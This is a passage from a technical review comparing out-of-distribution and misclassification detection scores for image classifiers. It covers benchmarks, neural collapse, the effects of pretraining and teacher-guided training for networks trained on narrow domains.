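Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, extend the joint task to covariate shift. They treat a test input as one to accept if the deployed classifier classifies it correctly and one to reject otherwise, so the correct decision for the same image can differ between networks. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of the images correctly, and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP classified 60.6%.

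Averly and Chao tested MSP, maximum logit, energy, ViM and GradNorm on several ImageNet networks. GradNorm multiplies the feature length by a measure of how far the softmax output is from uniform. Averly and Chao set each score's threshold to keep 95% of the correct predictions on ordinary images and examined each source of error separately.

MSP accepted the fewest mistakes on ordinary images with every network. It was also generally the best at separating correct from wrong predictions on four shifted versions of ImageNet. Accepting correct predictions on shifted images while rejecting mistakes on ordinary ones was the difficult part, and MSP separated these two groups much better than energy did.

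No score was best overall on eight sets of novel images. MSP tended to do worse than other scores on the most accurate networks, but it accepted the fewest novel images on the CLIP ResNet-50.

More accurate networks usually made all three kinds of error easier to detect. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, which includes label smoothing and more data augmentation, was an exception. It was more accurate than many of the other networks, but its scores let through more of its mistakes and more novel images.

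Averly and Chao also found that part of MSP's poor reputation comes from setting the threshold to keep 95% of all known-class inputs, including the misclassified ones. When they kept 95% of only the correctly classified inputs on a ResNet-50, all five scores accepted fewer novel images. MSP improved the most and matched the more elaborate methods.

### Recent tests of the joint task

In the 2026 benchmark *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues computed AURC on test sets that mix known and novel images. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a DeiT-B, a vision transformer, for ImageNet. The AURC multiplied by 1,000 was:

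| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Energy | 206 | 346 | 356 | 214 |
| Mahalanobis | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |
| Deep k-NN | 221 | 347 | 261 | 103 |
| ViM | 271 | 359 | 300 | 140 |
| SIRC, MSP with residual | 199 | 355 | 245 | 103 |
| Plug-in rule with residual | 199 | 357 | 245 | 103 |

AURC depends on how many novel images a test contains, so only AURC values within a column are comparable. On CIFAR-100, SIRC and the plug-in rule improved slightly on MSP in both columns, while energy, Deep k-NN and ViM beat MSP only on far images. On ImageNet, the only method tested that beat MSP was KL Matching, which is not in the table and had an AURC of 93 on the far images.

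The ImageNet result is striking because Li and colleagues tuned the other methods on some novel images, while plain MSP has nothing to tune. But the result comes from only one network, DeiT, on which energy was already poor at detecting novelty in the tests of GEN.

Heng and Soh give a further reason for caution about SIRC. They tested it with feature length on ordinary ImageNet images, with no novel inputs. SIRC did worse than MSP on both networks, with an AURC of 36.8 versus 33.2 on EVA and 163 versus 90.8 on CLIP. The gap on CLIP is large, so the assumption that the feature score barely affects known-class inputs needs checking on each network.

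Heng and Soh report that their own scores, which compare an input's distances to correctly and wrongly classified training examples, did best when the test included novel classes too. The density of wrong predictions covers both misclassified and novel inputs in principle, but these scores estimate it from mistakes on known classes. They can therefore detect a novel input only if it resembles those mistakes or lies far from the correct examples.

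### One threshold or two

For a fixed mixture of inputs, and when all errors count equally, no rule can do better than ranking inputs by a single number, their chance of error. Li and colleagues instead use separate thresholds for novelty and for mistakes, because they think one score can't easily detect both. Two thresholds just give the rejection boundary a different shape, a corner instead of ViM's line or SIRC's curve. Their practical advantage is that a user can tighten one without changing the other when novel inputs become more common.

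DS-F1 and DS-AURC can't show whether two thresholds help in use, since adding a second score can never make either measure worse. Li and colleagues therefore also ran a fairer test. They chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10, then applied them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits. The F1 score, the same balance that DS-F1 uses but at fixed thresholds, is in the first column, and its best possible value is in the second:

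| Rule | Thresholds from validation | Best thresholds for the test |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The combined rule, which uses two thresholds, outperformed the better single threshold by 1.1 points. Choosing its thresholds on a different kind of novel image from those in the test set reduced its performance by 5.9 points. The best MSP threshold for the rule was 0.93 on the validation images and 0.37 on the test images.

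### Choosing for a given deployment

Published rankings can't establish which score is best for a particular system, because the shares C, W and N depend on the network and the inputs it receives. A user can measure accuracy, and C and W for each candidate score, on a labelled sample of known-class inputs from the place of use, including inputs under the expected covariate shift. Measuring N requires examples of the novel inputs likely to occur. For a chest X-ray classifier, these might be images of other body parts or of diseases not among its classes.

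The sample must contain enough mistakes. With 81% accuracy, 1,000 known-class images yield about 190 mistakes, so if the estimated share of mistakes accepted is near 50%, its standard error is 3.6 points. That is precise enough to detect the 18-point gap between energy and MSP on Xia and Bouganis's ResNet-50, but probably not the 2-point gap between MSP and SIRC.

The upper bound on the error rate in Gogulapati's procedure for setting the threshold doesn't cover novel inputs if the calibration sample contains none. A threshold that gives score P an error rate of 10% on known classes gives it an error rate of 40% when half the inputs are novel.

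With these measurements, the user can compute the share of novel inputs at which one score overtakes the other. If all plausible values of ε lie on one side of that share, the user can choose a score without knowing ε exactly. Otherwise the user has to estimate ε by labelling a random sample of incoming inputs, including rejected ones. If 15 of 300 such inputs are novel, the true share is probably between 3% and 8%. That is far below the 23% at which Q overtakes P at equal costs, so this user should choose P.

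## Detecting new classes: how similarity and the trained network change the ranking

The share of novel inputs that a score accepts depends on what those inputs look like and on the network that computes the features. In its original tests on one ResNet-50, Deep k-NN rejected textures far better than energy did, but it was worse on plants and scenes. Deep k-NN may work well on inputs that look very unlike the known classes, whatever the network, or it may work well only with some networks. Only studies that vary both the inputs and the networks can show which explanation is right.

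### Twenty scores at three distances

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare 20 scores on four training sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SuperCIFAR-100 (CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones) and TinyImageNet (200 of ImageNet's classes). They use 280 copies of VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and 40 copies of a ViT pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these datasets. The copies differ in training set, random seed and other training settings.

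They use CLIP to sort the novel test sets by distance. Two measures compare a whole novel dataset with the known one, and two others compare each novel image with the closest known class, represented by its average image or its name. A clustering algorithm then divides the novel sets into near, mid and far. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the mid sets are house numbers and three collections of scenes, and the far sets are Places and Textures.

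These distances don't always match intuition. House numbers count as closer to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles than the Places photographs do, although by one of the four measures house numbers are the farthest of all.

For each distance, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank the scores on every test, then report the best score together with all those that a statistical test can't distinguish from it. Like Jaeger and colleagues, they compare novel inputs only with correctly classified known ones. The scores that appear most often among the winners are:

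| Inputs to reject | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on known classes | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
| Near novel inputs | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | No clear pattern; includes ViM, reconstruction errors and maximum logit |
| Mid novel inputs | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel reconstruction error |
| Far novel inputs | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of how close the nearest training examples are and how confidently the network classifies them. Reconstruction error is a close variant of the residual, and the kernel version uses a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. pNML estimates how much the prediction would change if the last layer were refitted to the input under each possible label.

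Plain Deep k-NN is not among the 20 scores. In Müller and Hein's ImageNet tests, it did worse than energy on the two closest novel sets and better on the three more distant ones. This resembles the VGG-13 pattern.

That pattern depends partly on how the test sets are grouped. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the more common division into near and far, energy, maximum logit and NNGuide won in both groups for CIFAR-10 on VGG-13. They conclude that two groups are too coarse to show the change. The result also suggests that the change is modest, since it disappears when the groups contain somewhat different datasets.

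### Two feature scores that are nearly logit scores

CTM and fDBD, which gain on VGG-13 as distance grows, are close relatives of the logits. CTM is the largest cosine between the features and any class's weight vector:

CTM = max_k (w_k · h) / (|w_k| |h|)

Apart from the bias, this is the maximum logit with the lengths of both vectors divided out. fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between the predicted class m and the other classes. It averages these distances and divides by how far the features lie from μ, the mean of all training features:

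fDBD = mean over k ≠ m of (z_m − z_k) / |w_m − w_k|, divided by |h − μ|

If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, as they nearly are in VGG-13, fDBD ranks inputs in the same order as LogitGap over all classes divided by |h − μ|. CTM uses no training data and fDBD needs only one average vector, so their success is weak evidence that comparing an input with stored training examples helps.

The division matters when a novel input has a long feature vector. In the toy network with three features, an input with features (10, 9, 8) has an energy score of 10.3, about twice that of the training example a, so a detector that uses energy accepts it. Its CTM is only 0.64, compared with 0.995 for a.

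Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the energy score's decline at greater distances to such unusually long feature vectors. They infer this from the rankings and do not report the lengths. Müller and Hein disagree with Sun and colleagues about whether novel inputs have longer feature vectors, so the explanation may not hold for every network.

### Neural collapse

The contrast between VGG-13 and the ViT may come from neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. As a classifier trains for a long time, the features of each class gather tightly around their mean. The class means become equally distant from the overall mean and spread as far apart in angle as possible. The cosine between any two class means, measured from the overall mean, is then −1/(K − 1) for K classes, so with three classes the means are 120 degrees apart. Each class's weight vector also comes to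 point towards its class mean.

In a fully collapsed network, the direction of the features is a very good test of whether an input is typical. Every known input lies almost exactly along one of the weight vectors, so its CTM is close to 1, while a novel input that falls between these directions has a lower CTM. If the weight vectors and class means point in different directions, CTM can be low even for ordinary known inputs. Scores such as the residual don't have this problem, because their main directions are computed from the training features.

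Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how closely the weight vectors, as a whole set, align with the class means. Expressed as a cosine, this alignment ranges from 0.94 to 0.98 on the VGG-13 networks but only from 0.37 to 0.57 on the ViTs. This fits the table of winners, where CTM is strong on VGG-13 and reconstruction errors are strong on the ViT.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say that CTM lost to fDBD on CIFAR-100 partly because alignment is weaker there and partly because the features cluster less tightly around their class means. Their measurements support the first reason, since CIFAR-100 has the weakest alignment of the four VGG-13 training sets. But they also measured slightly tighter clustering on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which fits the second reason less well.

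They also changed the features directly by discarding, before computing each score, the directions in which training features vary least. On VGG-13, keeping one set of main directions for all classes improved CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70% to 80% of comparisons. On the ViT, the largest gain came from keeping the main directions of the predicted class, which improved GradNorm in 25 of 32 comparisons. This is evidence that the shape of the features affects the ranking, and it is stronger than a correlation. However, a large gain didn't always make a score competitive. Mahalanobis distance improved a lot on VGG-13 but still wasn't among the best scores.

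### Choosing a score from the shape of the features

If collapse determines which scores work, networks with similar collapse measurements should have similar rankings. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this by correlating the difference in collapse measurements with the difference in rankings across pairs of trained networks. The correlation was 0.59 for the ViTs and 0.64, 0.68 and 0.31 for the three ways of training VGG-13.

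They then tried to choose scores for a network they had not used for fitting. For each score, they fitted a logistic regression on the VGG-13 results to predict whether that score would be among the winners. The regression's inputs were eight collapse measurements, the name of the training set, and whether the novel inputs were near, mid or far. They applied the regressions to 56 copies of ResNet-18, another convolutional network, and got a shortlist of about four to six scores for each case.

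The regret of a shortlist is the AUGRC of its best score minus the AUGRC of the best score overall. The strongest simple alternative was to use CTM every time:

| Novel inputs | Regret of the shortlist | Regret of always using CTM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1.02 | 2.07 | 51% |
| Mid | 1.18 | 3.52 | 67% |
| Far | 0.39 | 2.40 | 84% |

These reductions overstate what a user would gain. The regret counts only the best score on each shortlist, and identifying that score requires labelled novel inputs. Even a shortlist chosen at random has a large advantage over a single score. With 20 scores, the best of five random choices has an average rank of 3.5, compared with 10.5 for one random choice. The user also has to specify in advance whether the novel inputs will be near, mid or far.

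Another difficulty is that the ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks were trained on the same four datasets and tested on the same novel images. The collapse measurements may only identify a network's training set, and the regressions may then favor the scores that did well on that set. Leaving out the name of the training set raised the regret only to 1.45, 1.44 and 0.40, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier take as a sign that collapse carries most of the information. But the regret would rise just as little if the measurements identified the training set. A better baseline would pick whichever score did best on VGG-13 for the same training set and distance, but all their fixed baselines use one score throughout.

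The test also covers only a transfer between convolutional networks. When the choice was limited to logit-based scores, the method did worse than a fixed score on far inputs, with a regret of 4.99 versus 3.77.

### Pretraining or architecture

The VGG-13 and the ViT differ in more than architecture, since only the ViT had pretraining. That pretraining also covered the classes of TinyImageNet, one of the near novel sets for the CIFAR networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison in their tests on NINCO, their hand-checked set of novel images. They tested 26 networks, including several architectures both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. The FPR95, averaged over NINCO's 64 novel classes, was:

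| Network | Pretraining | MSP | Energy | Deep k-NN | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | yes | 51.9 | 36.9 | 62.7 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 32.6 |
| ViT-B | no | 69.5 | 68.1 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 69.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | yes | 47.2 | 43.3 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 42.4 | 41.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | no | 64.7 | 89.1 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 60.6 | 65.4 |
| BiT | yes | 67.8 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
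| BiT | no | 78.8 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 64.1 | 73.5 |

ViM is much better than MSP on the pretrained ViT but no better on the ViT without pretraining. Pretraining helps ViM almost as much on BiT, a convolutional network like ConvNeXt, where ViM has the best result in the row. ViM's strength on the ViT in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's study may therefore come more from pretraining than from the transformer architecture.

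The effect is clearest for Energy, which beat MSP on eight of the nine networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K but on only one of the 12 trained on ImageNet alone. Deep k-NN did worse than MSP on 15 of the 26 networks and tied on one. Relative Mahalanobis distance was the most dependable of these scores, beating MSP on 22 networks.

The kind of pretraining matters too. Two ViT-B networks that started from CLIP reached slightly higher ImageNet accuracy than the ViT-B in the table, but with Mahalanobis distance they accepted 52.7% and 55.7% of the novel images, about twice the 27.5% above.

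Some novel classes in NINCO also appear in ImageNet-21K, so a network's pretraining data may have included them. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared those classes with the rest and found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from pretraining on the novel classes, at least on NINCO.

### Very similar and very simple images

Within NINCO, novel classes that resemble training classes are still harder to detect. Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained ViT was the best combination Bitterwolf and colleagues found, yet it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it classified as bagels. Maximum logit improved on MSP mainly for the easier novel classes.

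Greater distance from the training data does not make feature-based scores better at rejecting very simple images. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones, and counted a score as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several sets on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM and Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all.

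A covered lens or a broken camera can produce such images, so these failures matter in practice. Mahalanobis++ corrected the failures on the SwinV2-B that Müller and Hein examined. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's far sets contain only photographs, so their rankings don't reflect this weakness.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) holds the architecture fixed. It tests 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, such as adversarial training, self-supervised learning and various ways of altering the training images. The novel inputs are of four kinds: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and synthetic. An analysis of variance divides the variation in AUROC among its sources:

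| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Kind of novel input | 34.2% |
| Match between network and score | 21.1% |
| Network | 9.7% |
| Network, score and kind of input together | 8.7% |
| Score | 7.1% |
| Match between score and kind of input | 5.3% |
| Match between network and kind of input | 3.4% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The largest share of the variation arises because some novel inputs are harder for every score, which doesn't change the ranking. Among the sources that do change it, how well the score suits the network explains four times as much as how well it suits the kind of input. On these networks, the best score therefore depends on the kind of input, but much more on how the network was trained.

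The combined effect of all three is mostly noise. Its F-value is 1.16, and it would be about 1 if there were no real effect. This suggests that the effects of network and novelty on the ranking are largely additive, so a score suited to a network keeps most of its advantage across kinds of novel input. However, the categories of novel input are broad, and each contains few datasets.

Training methods that improve accuracy can make novelty detection much worse. A newer TorchVision training recipe raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9%, but the average AUROC over all scores and novel sets fell from 89.1% to 74.3%. The recipe blends training images together and softens their labels, among other changes. The average length of the feature vectors shrank to about a third. On iNaturalist plants, FPR95 rose from 30.6% to 77.5% for maximum logit and from 16.8% to 88.6% for ReAct. ReAct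 caps large feature values, which this recipe had already made rare.

Deep k-NN and relative Mahalanobis distance were more stable across these recipes, and the same contrast appeared on four ViTs trained only on ImageNet. But Deep k-NN often performed worse than MSP on NINCO, so a stable score can still be a poor choice.

### Training on one narrow kind of image

The networks discussed so far learned from varied photographs, but many practical classifiers learn from only one kind of image, such as stained tissue or satellite pictures. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Hong Yang and colleagues argue that such narrow training removes information that every post-hoc score needs. All the tissue slides in a training set share the same stain and magnification, so these properties don't help to tell the classes apart. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't push the network to represent them, and a picture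 of a street may then produce features much like those of a slide.

They measure the loss of information with the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the training features vary. If λ̂_i is the share of variance in direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ λ̂_i log λ̂_i)

The effective rank equals 5 when the variance is spread evenly over five directions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after training on six classes of colon tissue, their effective rank was only 5.2. The effective rank was close to the number of classes on six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of waste, which vary a lot within each class.

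A theorem in the paper shows that Deep k-NN, MSP and energy can't separate known from novel inputs when the two groups look alike in the few directions that distinguish the classes and have almost no variation outside them. The argument extends to Mahalanobis distance when its covariance estimate limits how much small deviations can count.

The conditions hold only partly in practice. In almost every test, novel inputs varied more outside the main directions than known inputs. Suppose known inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some suppressed direction, and an image from another domain deviates by 0.05. If features vary by about 1 in other directions, this deviation barely changes the nearest-neighbour distance, but it amounts to five standard deviations in the Mahalanobis distance. The residual can also reveal it, because it excludes the main directions.

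The results follow this pattern. Hong Yang and colleagues tested each network on images from other domains and on classes they had held out from its own domain. They also tested a remedy called teacher-guided training. The AUROC for ResNet-50, averaged over the eight datasets, was:

| Score | Other domains, ordinary training | Other domains, teacher-guided | Held-out classes, ordinary training | Held-out classes, teacher-guided |
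|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.0 | 84.3 | 73.0 | 76.6 |
| Energy | 81.7 | 85.4 | 72.9 | 77.0 |
| Deep k-NN | 87.4 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.2 | 95.6 | 72.4 | 77.6 |
| ViM | 90.8 | 95.3 | 73.7 | 78.0 |

With ordinary training, every score was weak on held-out classes, and the choice of score hardly mattered. For images from other domains, Mahalanobis distance and ViM were about 10 points better than MSP and energy, so the claim that collapse makes all these scores fail is too strong there. Their performance was still poor for a task that looks easy. Catching 95% of these images meant rejecting 25.6% of the known-class images with Mahalanobis distance and 52.7% with energy.

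Medical imaging is a common case of narrow training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite two medical studies as evidence that feature-based scores can outperform softmax-based ones on medical images. One is OpenMIBOOD (2025), a set of benchmarks by Gutbrod and colleagues. Whether feature-based scores do better depends on how varied the data are and how the classes are structured.

### Learning from a broader network

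Teacher-guided training restores some of the missing information. The teacher is a DINOv2 network, which learned from a wide range of images and stays fixed throughout. The method first subtracts from the teacher's features the directions that distinguish the known classes. What remains describes properties such as style, texture and how the image was made. The classifier, or student, then learns to predict this remainder from its own features while it learns the labels. The loss is

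cross-entropy + λ (1 − cosine between predicted and actual remainder)

with λ = 1. After training, the teacher and the extra prediction layer are no longer needed, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 comparisons, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue. At the threshold that rejects 95% of images from other domains, the share of known images also rejected fell from 25.6% to 13.9% for Mahalanobis distance, from 26.4% to 15.7% for ViM, from 35.0% to 22.7% for Deep k-NN and from 52.7% to 41.7% for energy. Accuracy rose slightly on average but dropped by 4.1 points on yoga poses.

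The remedy helped much less with held-out classes. Even with it, catching 95% of them meant rejecting 59.1% of known images with Mahalanobis distance and 68.4% with Deep k-NN. The remedy also had little effect when the student itself started from DINOv2. In that case, the share of known images rejected by Mahalanobis distance to catch 95% of images from other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%.

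Mahalanobis distance computed on the teacher's features, without any student, had an AUROC of 99.6% for other domains but only 62.3% for held-out classes. With enough compute for a second network, running the teacher beside the classifier would therefore catch images from other domains better than teacher-guided training, and would leave the classifier unchanged. Either approach might also react to covariate shift, such as a new scanner, and reject slides that the classifier labels correctly. The tests contain only novel inputs, so they don't measure how often this would happen.

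### Separating the possible causes

The evidence suggests that the trained network influences the ranking most, but it doesn't establish that collapse is the reason. Networks with different collapse measurements also differed in training data, pretraining or recipe. Researchers could isolate the effect of collapse by comparing copies of one network saved throughout its training, because the dataset and architecture would stay the same while the features gathered more tightly around their class means. If collapse explains the VGG-13 results, CTM should overtake the residual and ViM on far inputs as training goes on, and should do so at similar levels of collapse on different datasets.

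Distance also needs a cleaner test, because the near and far sets in current benchmarks differ in resolution, style and source as well as in content. Such a test would hold out classes from a single collection of photographs. For a classifier of dog breeds, these could be unfamiliar breeds, then other mammals, then vehicles, all photographed in similar ways. The scores tested should include Deep k-NN, Mahalanobis++, ViM, energy, GEN and CTM.

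A method for choosing scores would then have to select a single score, not a shortlist, for networks trained on datasets not used to fit the method. The baseline should be a simple table that gives the best score for each distance and type of pretraining. Collapse measurements would be worth computing before deployment if they picked better scores than the table. Otherwise, a user could choose just as well by looking up how the network was trained and consulting the table.
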